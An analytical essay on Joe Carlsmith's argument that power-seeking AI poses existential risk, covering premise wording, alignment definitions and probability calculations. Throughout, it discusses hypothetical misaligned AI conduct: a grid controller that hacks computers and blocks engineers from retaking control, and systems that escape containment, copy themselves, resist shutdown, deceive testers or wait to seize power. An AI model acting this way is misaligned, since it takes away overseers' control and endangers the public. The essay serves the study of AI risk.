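# Power-seeking as misaligned behavior on some inputs in Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk from AI

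## The six-premise argument and how it defines power-seeking

The hypothesized danger of power-seeking AI is that AI systems more capable than people will try to gain and keep control over money, computers, institutions or people, and that humanity will be unable to take it back. The systems would seek control because it helps them reach whatever goals they have. Joe Carlsmith gives one of the fullest statements of the case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He breaks the worry into six premises and attaches a probability to each. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls Carlsmith's version a leading formulation but argues that its main support is too weak.

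Carlsmith starts from the idea that intelligent agents can deliberately change the world, as humans did in building Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider, and that human brains are probably nowhere near the limit of what such agents could do. He therefore describes building agents much more intelligent than ourselves as "playing with fire". He does not rely heavily on the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, he notes, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces advanced AI.

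Carlsmith distinguishes this danger from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent with bad objectives might work against the people who want to stop it, and might be cleverer than they are.

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that seek power because it helps them achieve other goals. He mentions the possibility of systems that value power for its own sake but sets it aside. The systems don't have to seek power all the time, or in most situations. Under his central definition, one situation is enough, provided the system actually encounters it. Most of this section is about that definition, which only makes sense in the context of the argument it supports.

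### The six premises

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, a date Carlsmith picked so that many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. Each probability supposes that the earlier premises are true. In plain words, with the figures he gave in 2021:

1. It becomes possible, and affordable, to build AI systems that are highly capable at tasks which bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power would do for them. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. (65%)
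2. People have strong incentives to build them. (80%)
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough for someone to use. (40%)
4. Some APS systems in use do meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the damage adds up to more than $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. (65%)
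5. Some of this power-seeking grows, taken together, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. (40%)
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically cuts the value of the futures still open to humanity. (95%)

A few of these premises are easy to misread. By "incentives" in premise 2, Carlsmith means more than a desire for APS systems as such. If people will pay for tables, and the only cheap way to make them is from flammable wood, then in his usage there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the fire risk. So premise 2 could hold because planning and awareness of the world are useful in themselves, or because the easiest training methods produce them anyway. Premise 3 claims that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that seem fine, not that they are impossible or even very hard to build in absolute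 terms. Premise 5 does not require a single dominant system, since many systems, each pursuing its own ends, could together leave humans without power.

Carlsmith intends the trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 to be high but well short of the end of the world. For comparison, he cites costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for Chernobyl, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone.

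Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which is Carlsmith's headline estimate of about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for routes to the same catastrophe that don't satisfy one of the premises, such as a system that escapes from a laboratory without anyone choosing to release it. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, and the report still lists the 2021 figures for the individual premises, so it doesn't show which of them changed.

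Carlsmith asks readers to hold his estimates lightly. With low-end and high-end guesses for each premise, the product ranges from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Long chains of conditional probabilities are also known to push the total down, because people are reluctant to put very high numbers on any one step. To check for this, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is again about 5%, but he already had that figure in mind when he chose the numbers. Rohin Shah provided a slightly better check in the *Alignment Newsletter* by putting his own figures into the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, then decided he had been too low on premise 4 and moved to about 4%. Shah attributed the remaining gap to his greater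 optimism about possible remedies, and called the difference tiny next to the overall uncertainty.

The definition of power-seeking matters most in premises 3 and 4, whose wording can substantially affect the final estimate. Carlsmith assigns them 40% and 65%, which multiply to 26%. Someone who accepted all his other figures but was certain of these two would estimate the overall risk at about 20% instead of 5%, while someone who gave the pair only a 5% chance of both being true would estimate it at about 1%.

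### What makes a system an APS system

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business or military strategy. The system need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith says he is erring on the side of including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

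Agentic planning means that a system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's central example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A system counts, whatever its inner mechanism, if it does something close enough to planning that an observer can predict its behavior by treating it as a planner. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, qualifies, and various self-driving cars do too, as Carlsmith understands them. Thermostats and forest fires do not, however reliably they bring about a certain result. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, if it is only producing the text of a plan and not using a plan to choose what it does.

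Carlsmith says he is not assuming that an agentic planner plans in all circumstances, or that its objectives stay the same from one circumstance to another. Given this, it makes little sense to ask whether a system is a power-seeker in general rather than what it does on a given input.

A system has strategic awareness if the models it uses in planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the physical environment. Roughly, it could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could, and it uses that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars probably lack it too, though he says he has not looked into it. A system like GPT-3,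 the OpenAI language model that was prominent when he wrote, might have learned a great deal about the world from its training text and still not qualify, since it must also use that knowledge in planning.

None of these three properties includes seeking power. Strategic awareness comes closest, but it is knowledge about power, and a political scientist can understand how coups succeed without ever attempting one. To get from these properties to power-seeking, Carlsmith needs a further claim, instrumental convergence, which is roughly that capable planners with faulty objectives will tend to find power useful and seek it. He describes this claim as empirical, not conceptual, so he accepts that an APS system that never seeks power is possible in principle.

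### Misaligned behavior

Carlsmith focuses on one of the many ways AI systems can fail their designers, misaligned behavior, which he defines as "unintended behavior that arises specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives."

Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose designer wants it to make money on the stock market. If it buys a stock that then falls, the designer did not intend the loss, but Carlsmith does not count the trade as misaligned, because the system was trying to make money and got a forecast wrong. Misaligned behavior is typically competent, such as skillfully moving the money somewhere the designer never wanted it to go. In a March 2022 talk, he drew the same distinction with an employee, for whom giving a bad presentation is a failure of competence, while stealing the company's money in some really smart way is a failure of alignment.

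Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of when to blame a system's objectives and when to blame something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep. He credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with a complication in the trading case. If we hold fixed the system's false belief that the stock will rise, we would have been better off had it been trying to *lose* money, so in a sense it was trying to do something we did not want. "Intended" is also imprecise. Nobody at DeepMind foresaw each of AlphaGo's moves, yet its strong play was surely intended. If a company thinks its system is quite likely to grab power, would rather it did not, and releases it anyway, Carlsmith counts the resulting power-seeking as unintended, though he concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". A reckless developer therefore cannot make a system's power-seeking count as intended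 merely by having foreseen it.

Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behavior that consists of active efforts to gain or keep power. Carlsmith loosely defines power as whatever tends to be useful to many different agents with many different aims. His examples include breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, getting money or computing resources without permission, misleading people about one's goals, and resisting being shut down or retrained. Failed attempts count too, and Carlsmith separately discusses how hard it might be to get from seeking power to having it under premise 5. Some instances are not alarming, such as a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise does what humans tell it.

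### Full and practical alignment

The definitions so far apply to pieces of behavior. To describe a whole system, Carlsmith defines the relevant situations by the inputs the system receives. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt for a language model. Changing the system's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, does not count as an input. He compares the system to a soldier, whose loyalty need not survive arbitrary brain surgery. Power-seeking still counts if the system does it using a skill it learned from an ordinary input.

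Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would not behave in misaligned ways on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. This includes extremely unlikely inputs, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning all striking the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond, but not inputs that would require different laws of physics. A system is practically aligned if it does not behave in misaligned ways on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. Carlsmith defines *fully PS-aligned* and *practically PS-aligned* in the same way, but considers only misaligned power-seeking (PS).

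It helps to put these last two in terms of sets. Carlsmith calls the inputs on which a system seeks power in misaligned ways its "bad inputs", but he uses no symbols; the letters here are only a shorthand for his definitions. Let *B* be the set of a system's bad inputs, drawn from everything that is physically possible, and let *D* be the set of inputs that it actually receives. Then:

- the system is fully PS-aligned if *B* is empty (*B* = ∅);
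- it is practically PS-aligned if *B* and *D* do not overlap (*B* ∩ *D* = ∅);
- it is practically PS-misaligned if they share at least one member (*B* ∩ *D* ≠ ∅).

Full PS-alignment guarantees practical PS-alignment, because if no input would lead a system to misaligned power-seeking, then none of the inputs it receives will. The reverse does not hold, since a system might have many inputs that would lead to such behavior and never receive any of them.

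The definition makes practical PS-misalignment much easier to show than practical PS-alignment. A system is practically PS-misaligned if it seeks power in a misaligned way on a single input, even if it receives that input only once. Showing that it is practically PS-aligned therefore requires ruling out such behavior on every input it will ever receive. The frequency, duration and scale of the behavior don't affect the classification.

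*B* depends on the system's objectives and capabilities, while *D* depends largely on the world, including who uses the system, what they ask of it, and what goes wrong. Two copies of one system can therefore have the same *B* while only one of them is practically PS-aligned, because they are used in different settings. For an unreleased system, *D* consists of the inputs it would receive if released, which is why Carlsmith writes "if deployed" into premise 3. He counts a system as deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains real influence. *D* includes inputs from training and testing as well as use, so a system that tries to break out of its test environment is practically PS-misaligned even before it is released.

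Carlsmith describes developers' task as making sure that the system's objectives cause no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and then making sure that it receives only inputs from that set. They can do this by shrinking *B* or by steering *D* away from it. The more they shrink *B*, the less they have to control what the system encounters, and if *B* is empty they need not control it at all. Carlsmith would much prefer an empty *B*. He regards a system that would seize power in some physically possible circumstance as at least a "red flag", since its good behavior depends on people correctly predicting or limiting what it will encounter. But he writes that "it's practical alignment that we care about."

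For Carlsmith, whether a system is fully aligned depends on how it would respond with the abilities it actually has. It does not have to remain safe if given unlimited abilities, a test that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed. It also does not have to share its designers' values, so a cleaning robot could be fully aligned without them. Nor does every outcome have to be good, because a system with the right objectives can still be mistaken or deceived.

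Carlsmith would presumably have put premise 3 well above 40% if it had been about full rather than practical PS-alignment. He expects full PS-alignment of APS systems to be "very difficult", especially if developers keep producing systems by searching for whatever scores well on some external measure, without understanding or directly controlling the systems' objectives. He finds practical PS-alignment much harder to judge because it depends on how a system's abilities, objectives and circumstances fit together, and developers have some control over each. It seems possible to him that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training "goes a long way". Using the practical definition weakens the case for premise 3 because it makes safe systems easier to build, since a system still qualifies if it never meets the inputs that would lead it to seek power.

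### One system through every category

Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid, whose designers want it to supply both town A and town B. The cases below extend this example to cover all the points above.

Suppose first that the system's objectives are just what the designers wanted. One winter night it underestimates demand, and town B loses electricity. Some people may be hurt, but the system was trying to serve both towns and, like the stock trader, got a forecast wrong.

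In Carlsmith's example, an AI system that distributes electricity has a faulty objective, and during certain kinds of storm it deliberately and competently sends electricity only to town A. He uses the case to show that misaligned behavior can be harmful without threatening humanity's whole future. The system does not try to extend or keep its control, and if the engineers take it offline the next morning, it does not resist. Suppose that it would not seek or try to keep power on any possible input.

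In the next version of the case, the system favors town A in ordinary storms and does nothing more. But in a storm more severe than any the region has seen, it would break into other organizations' computers to get the processing power to work out how to keep town A supplied, and it would block the engineers from taking back control of the grid. Carlsmith names both the hacking and the resistance as things that would turn his grid case into power-seeking. No such storm occurs in the twenty years the system runs before the company retires it.

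In the last case the storm comes. Assuming that ordinary storms occur in every version, the verdicts are as follows.

| The grid system | Fully aligned | Practically aligned | Fully PS-aligned | Practically PS-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges demand, right objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Favors town A in storms, never seeks power | No | No | Yes: *B* is empty | Yes |
| Would seize computers in an extreme storm, which never comes | No | No | No: *B* contains that storm | Yes: *B* and *D* do not overlap |
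| The extreme storm comes | No | No | No | No: *B* and *D* overlap |

The systems in the last two rows have identical weights and differ only in the weather they encounter. On Carlsmith's definition, the climate can therefore decide whether a system is practically PS-misaligned, even though examining the two systems would reveal no difference. The system in the bottom row counts as practically PS-misaligned because of what it does on a single night, possibly after years of unremarkable service.

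Even if the hacking succeeds, that night's regional blackout and hijacked servers would cause far less than the trillion dollars of damage in premise 4. They could still count toward the total, because Carlsmith counts damage collectively across all the APS systems in use. So a small amount of misaligned power-seeking can make a system practically PS-misaligned, but the argument's conclusion requires much more to happen, through many such systems or a few very capable ones.

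### Where the inputs drop out of the wording

Carlsmith has worded premises 3 and 4 in several ways, and the differences affect how a reader understands the argument. The fullest wording is in the introduction to the 2021 report. The abstract is looser, and the last main section, where he assigns the probabilities, uses the defined term instead. In March 2023, Carlsmith announced in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that he had cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited. Thorstad reproduces the premises from that chapter, which he dates to 2025. Apart from his labels and his removal of the conditional structure, they match the abstract's loose wording.

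| Where | Premise 3: the safe systems that are hard to build | Premise 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, 2021 | Ones that would not seek power in unintended ways "on any of the inputs they'd encounter if deployed" | Some deployed systems "will be exposed to inputs" on which they do so, with high impact |
| Probabilities section, 2021 | Ones that "would be practically PS-aligned if deployed" | Still refers to inputs, with "misaligned" in place of "unintended" |
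| Abstract, 2021, and the 2025 chapter | "Aligned" ones | "some such misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways" |

In the probabilities section, Carlsmith drops the phrase about inputs from premise 3, but it is still part of the definition of "practically PS-aligned". He also adds there that the people making decisions may not know which kind of system they have. The abstract and the chapter leave the inputs out of both premises and do not indicate that "misaligned" is short for a term about power-seeking.

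Thorstad describes the 2021 argument as a "slightly expanded" version of the later one. That is fair as to length, but the two arguments divide their claims among the premises differently. In the 2021 argument, a system that would be practically PS-misaligned if deployed will, by definition, seek power on at least one input once someone deploys it. Premise 4 therefore does not have to establish that the system is inclined to seek power. It adds that people deploy such systems and that the damage is very large. Carlsmith's reasons for leaving a 35% chance that premise 4 is false fit this reading. He expects earlier and smaller incidents to have made people more cautious, he thinks the systems may be limited in ability or in how far ahead they plan, and he expects companies and governments to try hard to avoid mistakes on that scale. He does not list the possibility that the systems turn out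 not to be inclined to seek power.

In the short wording alone, power-seeking seems to enter only at premise 4. On this reading, premise 3 is about systems that are misaligned in some general sense, and premise 4 needs a reason why such systems would seek power. Thorstad reads the argument this way. He labels the fourth premise "Power-Seeking", treats misalignment, for simplicity, as a property of a system's goals, and points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in that sense. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes a similar split, claiming that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals and, separately, that some of those systems will seek power to achieve them, though it notes that its claims are not identical to Carlsmith's premises.

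Carlsmith probably did not change his mind when the wording changed, since the 2021 abstract already contained the loose version, a few lines above the precise one. The precise version moves the question of motive to premise 3, where Carlsmith has to explain why systems that seek power on some input they encounter would be so much easier to build than systems that never do.

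## The case that power-seeking on some inputs is enough

Under Carlsmith's definition, an AI system could follow instructions, pass its tests and do useful work for years, and still be practically PS-misaligned if one situation it met led it to seek power its designers did not intend it to have. It is much easier to believe that advanced AI systems will be misaligned in this sense than that they will constantly scheme for control. The definition also means the argument does not depend on several assumptions that people often think it needs.

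### What the argument does without

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith tries not to assume that an AI is a utility maximizer, an agent that always picks whatever gives the highest expected score on a single fixed scale. His APS systems may have objectives that are complicated, short-term or different from one situation to the next. They may plan only when given a task, and have no objectives of their own in between. We would expect a maximizer to seek power whenever the gain to its score outweighed the downsides. We have less reason to expect this of a less consistent system, but it still meets the definition of misaligned power-seeking if, on even one input, it plans toward a faulty objective and seeks power because that would help.

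He takes a similar view of people. Some critics object that most humans plan well and understand power, yet don't spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith replies that it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but that most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Whether an agent seeks power depends on how its abilities, objectives and circumstances combine. The example supports his point about circumstances, but it gives less support to the claim about misalignment, because picking up the check isn't wrong and many people who would do it wouldn't rob a bank.

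The argument also doesn't require a single AI to take over the world. Many systems of similar ability could leave humans in the position of chimpanzees, who are disempowered even though no single person or institution rules the Earth.

Carlsmith's argument does not need a sudden leap in capability. He separates five things that people conflate when they discuss such a leap: fast progress, progress that breaks with the historical trend, one group pulling far ahead of everyone else, feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, and a single system that keeps improving itself. He thinks they could make an important difference, but that serious risks can arise without any of them.

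Without a sudden leap in capabilities or a dominant system, the harm probably has to come from the combined misbehavior of many systems. This fits a definition that counts a system as misaligned even if it misbehaves only rarely. But gradual progress also gives people more time to notice and correct early failures, and Carlsmith is less sure that premise 5 holds in slower scenarios. The argument still works without a leap, though its conclusion is less probable.

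### Three claims, from strongest to weakest

Someone who says that an AI system "would seek power" could mean any of the following:

- The most-inputs claim: the system seeks power in misaligned ways on most of the inputs it receives.
- The actual-input claim: it does so on at least one input it receives.
- The possible-input claim: it would do so on at least one physically possible input, whether or not it ever receives that input.

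Each claim implies the ones below it. If *B* is the set of bad inputs and *D* is the set of inputs the system receives, the most-inputs claim is that more than half of *D* lies in *B*, the actual-input claim is that *B* and *D* overlap, and the possible-input claim is that *B* isn't empty. A system is practically PS-misaligned exactly when the actual-input claim is true of it. A system that isn't fully PS-aligned satisfies the possible-input claim but may not satisfy the other two. One example is the electrical grid system that would seize computers in a storm that never happens.

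It's hard to see how a system that sought power on most inputs would get out of the laboratory. If it openly sought power on a random half of its inputs, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through twenty tests without doing so. Carlsmith doesn't expect developers to deliberately release systems that behave too badly to be useful, and he worries more about systems that behave well enough for people to want them.

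An exception would be a system that behaves well in testing because release would give it more influence. Carlsmith counts misleading people about one's goals as a form of power-seeking, so such a system might satisfy the most-inputs claim while appearing to behave perfectly. He thinks this is possible but describes it as a fairly specific behavior, limited to systems that care about getting released, have enough to gain from it, and escape detection. The actual-input claim covers these systems as well as ones that were genuinely well-behaved until they encountered something new.

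Other philosophers state the worry without mentioning inputs. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that, given certain assumptions, advanced AI will probably seek power in dangerous ways while pursuing its goals. This could mean either the most-inputs claim or the actual-input claim. On either reading, it is stronger than practical PS-misalignment, because Carlsmith doesn't require the behavior to be dangerous.

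### What instrumental convergence establishes

Carlsmith's main reason to expect power-seeking is a hypothesis he calls *Instrumental Convergence*. He writes that if an APS system is less than fully aligned, and some of its misaligned behavior involves strategically aware planning in pursuit of faulty objectives, then in general and by default "we should expect it to be less-than ..."

A system is less than fully PS-aligned if it would seek power in misaligned ways on at least one physically possible input. So even if the hypothesis holds for every APS system built with faulty objectives, it shows only that each of them would do this on some possible input. Premise 3 concerns the inputs that the systems would actually receive. The hypothesis could be true even if none of them ever received an input that would lead it to seek power in this way.

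Carlsmith argues for the hypothesis on the grounds that power helps with almost any objective, nearly by definition. If a system plans toward an objective its designers didn't want, and understands how power would help, it will generally have a reason to seek it. Whether a system could plan this way without ever considering plans that involve power is a separate dispute. As a rudimentary illustration, Carlsmith cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned anything for handling the objects, but both learned strategies that depended on controlling them. For example, the hiders used blocks to shut the seekers out and locked away a ramp the seekers could have used to get in.

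This is decent evidence that agents can learn to control useful things without anyone rewarding them for it. But as Carlsmith says, the environment was very simple, it isn't clear how much planning the agents did, and the trainers weren't trying to discourage them from taking the blocks. Developers of an APS system presumably would train it not to take things, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the tendency would remain after such training.

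Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally examines whether an agent with randomly chosen goals would tend to seek power. He models the agent as an expected utility maximizer, an assumption Carlsmith avoids, and represents ignorance about its goals by drawing them from a distribution that favors no outcome over any other. He concludes that the idea that power is useful for most goals is at least partly true. But he also proves that neither power nor any other such widely useful goal can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, knowing that power is generally useful isn't enough to predict which option the agent will take unless we also know something about what it wants.

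Tarsney adds that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This helps Carlsmith with the possible-input claim, since some physically possible input surely offers an agent such a chance. It helps less with ordinary inputs, such as a request to schedule a meeting, where a general theory of power may imply nothing about the agent's options.

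Tarsney also lists the other premises needed to argue from a default tendency to seek power to a catastrophe. One is that it is hard to be very confident, before releasing an AI, that training has removed the tendency. The other is that a superhuman AI that valued power would be dangerous. He isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument, partly because he thinks it's unclear whether reliably removing such tendencies will be hard. Thorstad is more critical and argues that the conclusion needs a much stronger claim about power-seeking than anyone has established.

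Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, separates the conditions for an AI to try to take over. The AI must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its goals must have certain features, and its overall incentives must favor the attempt. He assumes that the AI must see some realistic chance of success. Takeover is a much narrower category than the power-seeking in his 2021 definition, but separating the conditions shows why inputs matter. Two systems with the same goals and planning ability could act differently because only one gets a good opportunity.

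### From a possible input to an actual one

Carlsmith tries to close this gap at the end of his discussion of deployment. He argues that if systems that seem useful but seek power in misaligned ways on some inputs are much easier to build than systems that never do, people will be strongly tempted to use some of the first kind. If it is also difficult to predict and control what those systems encounter and how they respond, some of them will probably receive such inputs in the real world. He thinks both conditions are plausible, especially if the world is changing fast, if nobody understands the systems very well, or if the systems have been deceiving the people who test them.

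An example Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Evan Hubinger shows how a faulty objective can stay hidden. A developer trains an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The AI might learn to look for the arrow instead of the exit. It would then perform perfectly in training, and nobody would discover the faulty objective until the AI met a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Looking for an arrow isn't power-seeking, but a system could similarly learn to respect human control only in the kinds of situations that came up in training.

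The developer could test the AI on mazes with the arrow in the wrong place, or use it only in mazes that look like the training ones. Carlsmith discusses comparable options for APS systems. Developers could give a system short-term objectives, so that slow schemes for gaining power would not help achieve them. They could make it good at cancer research and bad at hacking. They could also keep it off the internet, or monitor it closely enough that it would lose more than it gained by misbehaving.

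Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor named Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement can work well even though Bob doesn't share his employer's goals, because Bob earns a fee, has no access to the company's bank account, and would face consequences for stealing. If Bob were much better at hacking or avoiding detection, the same precautions might fail. Carlsmith thinks similar precautions could work for AI, but that developers will be under pressure to make systems more capable and general, and to give them longer-term tasks, all of which make the precautions harder to maintain.

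This is why he can expect full PS-alignment to be very difficult and still give premise 3 only 40%. It is much harder to judge whether a system that would seek power on some inputs will ever receive them. Developers might be able to train away many tendencies toward power-seeking if they keep realistic control over what the system can do and where people use it. He also expects ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems beforehand, unless the systems are successfully deceptive.

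### How rare is rare enough?

Carlsmith mentions that small risks can accumulate over time and across many developers, but he doesn't put numbers on this. A simple calculation gives a sense of how demanding "no bad input, ever" could be. Suppose that each input a system receives has the same small chance *p* of being a bad one, independently of the others. The chance that it meets at least one bad input among *n* inputs is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results look like this:

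| Chance that any one input is bad | At least one in a million inputs | At least one in ten million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| 1 in ten million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a hundred million | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1% |

If a hundred thousand people each used a system ten times a day, it would receive ten million inputs in ten days. A system that sought power on one input in a million would seem extremely safe by ordinary standards, but on these assumptions it would almost certainly be practically PS-misaligned. To keep the chance of even one failure in ten million inputs below 1%, the developer would need to reduce the rate to about one in a billion.

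Testing wouldn't easily show that the developer had succeeded. A system that fails on one in a million inputs has a 37% chance of getting through a million tests without a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure, and the test inputs would have to resemble those the system receives in use.

These numbers are not estimates for real systems, mainly because the independence assumption is unrealistic. Bad inputs probably come in clumps. The extreme storm might give the grid system thousands of them in one night and then none for decades. Suppose bad inputs are still one in a million on average but always arrive in runs of a thousand. The chance of meeting any in a million inputs then drops from 63% to about 0.1%, although a system that met one would meet a thousand.

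Nobody knows *p*, and it could be zero. If we think there is a 50% chance that a system has no bad inputs, then the chance that it ever meets one is at most 50%, even if it runs forever. Combining a tiny guessed rate with a huge number of inputs can make a failure look inevitable when much of the uncertainty is about whether the system has the problem at all.

Other departures from independence increase the risk. Some users may look for inputs that cause power-seeking. Copies of a system have the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to seek power may well lead all of them to do it at once. A capable system might also wait to seek power until it had a good chance of succeeding. Carlsmith describes systems with long-term objectives that behave well long after release because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk, and then change course when, for example, other AI systems have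 caused enough disruption. Good behavior on ten million inputs would be weak evidence about what such a system would do next.

Carlsmith compares practically PS-misaligned systems to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory, since both could spread and become harder to stop. He thinks a facility storing a virus that could kill almost everyone should be able to survive a nuclear attack, though nobody expects that of a bridge. If a single failure could be that bad, a one-in-a-billion target for failure is reasonable or even too lax.

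But the definition sets no minimum size, and a single failure may be trivial. One of Carlsmith's examples of an easily corrected problem is an AI that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory notices and shuts it down. That attempt could make the AI practically PS-misaligned. Suppose, for illustration, that failures occur once in a million inputs and do a million dollars of damage each. At least one failure is then almost certain within ten million inputs, but the damage averages one dollar per input, so reaching the trillion dollars in premise 4 would take about a trillion inputs. Showing that some failure is bound to happen therefore does very little to show that the total damage will be large, unless there is a reason to expect some failures to be much bigger than others.

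### A low bar for misalignment is a high bar for alignment

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of building an APS system that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed with the difficulty of building one that would be practically PS-misaligned but still looks attractive to deploy. The same threshold separates aligned from misaligned systems, so moving it makes one task easier and the other harder.

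If we counted a system as misaligned only when it sought power on most of its inputs, aligned systems would be easy to build, since one that sought power on a third of its inputs would count as aligned. Misaligned systems that anyone would want to use would be hard to build, because only a very good deceiver could hide that much power-seeking. Premise 3 would then probably be false.

The possible-input standard has the opposite effect. A system would count as aligned only if it behaved well on every physically possible input, so a perfectly useful system would count as misaligned because of an input that nobody will ever give it. Premise 3 would then probably be true. Carlsmith's own standard falls between the two, which is part of why the premise is so hard to assess.

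If premise 3 is true on the most-inputs standard, it must also be true on the actual-input standard, and therefore on the possible-input standard. Each looser standard for misalignment makes an aligned system at least as hard to build, and an attractive misaligned one at least as easy. So anyone who accepts Carlsmith's 40% for the actual-input version should give the possible-input version at least 40%. Carlsmith never gives a probability for the possible-input version, but if he had given it 90%, moving from possible to actual inputs would cut the probability by more than half.

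Premise 3 also requires the misaligned systems to look attractive. Even if safe systems are quite hard to build, the premise fails if attractive unsafe ones are about as hard. Carlsmith says he is unsure about both this relative difficulty and the absolute difficulty of practical PS-alignment.

Carlsmith argues that the safe version of a technology is generally harder to build, because safety is an extra property that takes extra effort. It's easier to build a plane that can fly than one that can fly safely in many conditions, and easier to cause a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. This alone gives little support to premise 3, which requires safe systems to be *much* harder to build, and he acknowledges that people often reach adequate safety standards in the end. So he adds reasons to think that APS systems are unusual. Developers may not understand how they work, the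 systems may try to pass tests they should fail, and mistakes may be too damaging to learn from.

Carlsmith's 40% is in some tension with a literal reading of "any of the inputs". If a widely used system receives billions of inputs, and one trivial attempt to gain power is enough to make it misaligned, then useful systems that never make such an attempt would probably be much harder to build. His grounds for optimism also don't quite meet the definition, since training that removes "many tendencies" toward power-seeking might leave a few, and one could be enough. The 40% would be easier to understand if he had more serious attempts in mind, or if he thought of power-seeking less as a random error and more as a motive that a system either has or lacks, but he doesn't say whether he does.

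### Where deployment comes in

None of the six premises is specifically about whether people would deploy practically PS-misaligned systems. Carlsmith does spend a section of his report on this question, and the reasons people might deploy such systems matter a great deal to the argument. The introduction's wording of premise 2 mentions incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but this covers APS systems in general, including safe ones. Premise 3 is about what systems would do if deployed. Premise 4 begins with "some deployed APS systems," so it assumes that deployment has happened.

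The 65% for premise 4 is therefore the probability that people deploy some of the practically PS-misaligned systems and that the resulting damage exceeds $1 trillion. Carlsmith doesn't split the figure, but the chance of deployment must be at least 65%. If deployment were 90% likely, for example, the chance of that much damage given deployment would be about 72%. Someone who thinks that no responsible company would release such a system, and that irresponsible ones won't be able to, should object to premise 4 even if they accept premise 3.

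Readers who assign their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises could easily count the same caution twice. Carlsmith lowers his probability for premise 3 partly because regulation, liability and the threat of public backlash make doubtful systems less attractive to deploy. He lowers his probability for premise 4 partly because companies and governments will have strong incentives to avoid failures on the scale that premise describes. Lowering both is legitimate if the incentives in premise 4 are additional to those already counted in premise 3. His three-premise version makes the steps even harder to separate, since its last premise, which he puts at 20%, covers everything from deployment to existential catastrophe.

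| Step in the argument | Where it sits | Carlsmith's 2021 figure |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | Premise 1 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | Premise 2 | 80% |
| A system that plans toward faulty objectives would seek power on some possible input | Instrumental convergence, which supports premise 3 | None |
| Systems that would do so on an input they'd actually meet, and still look attractive, are much easier to build than safe ones | Premise 3 | 40% |
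| People deploy some of these systems | Premise 4 | None of its own |
| Their power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage | Premise 4 | 65%, including deployment |
| It grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Premise 5 | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | Premise 6 | 95% |

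## The objection that the conclusion needs a much stronger claim

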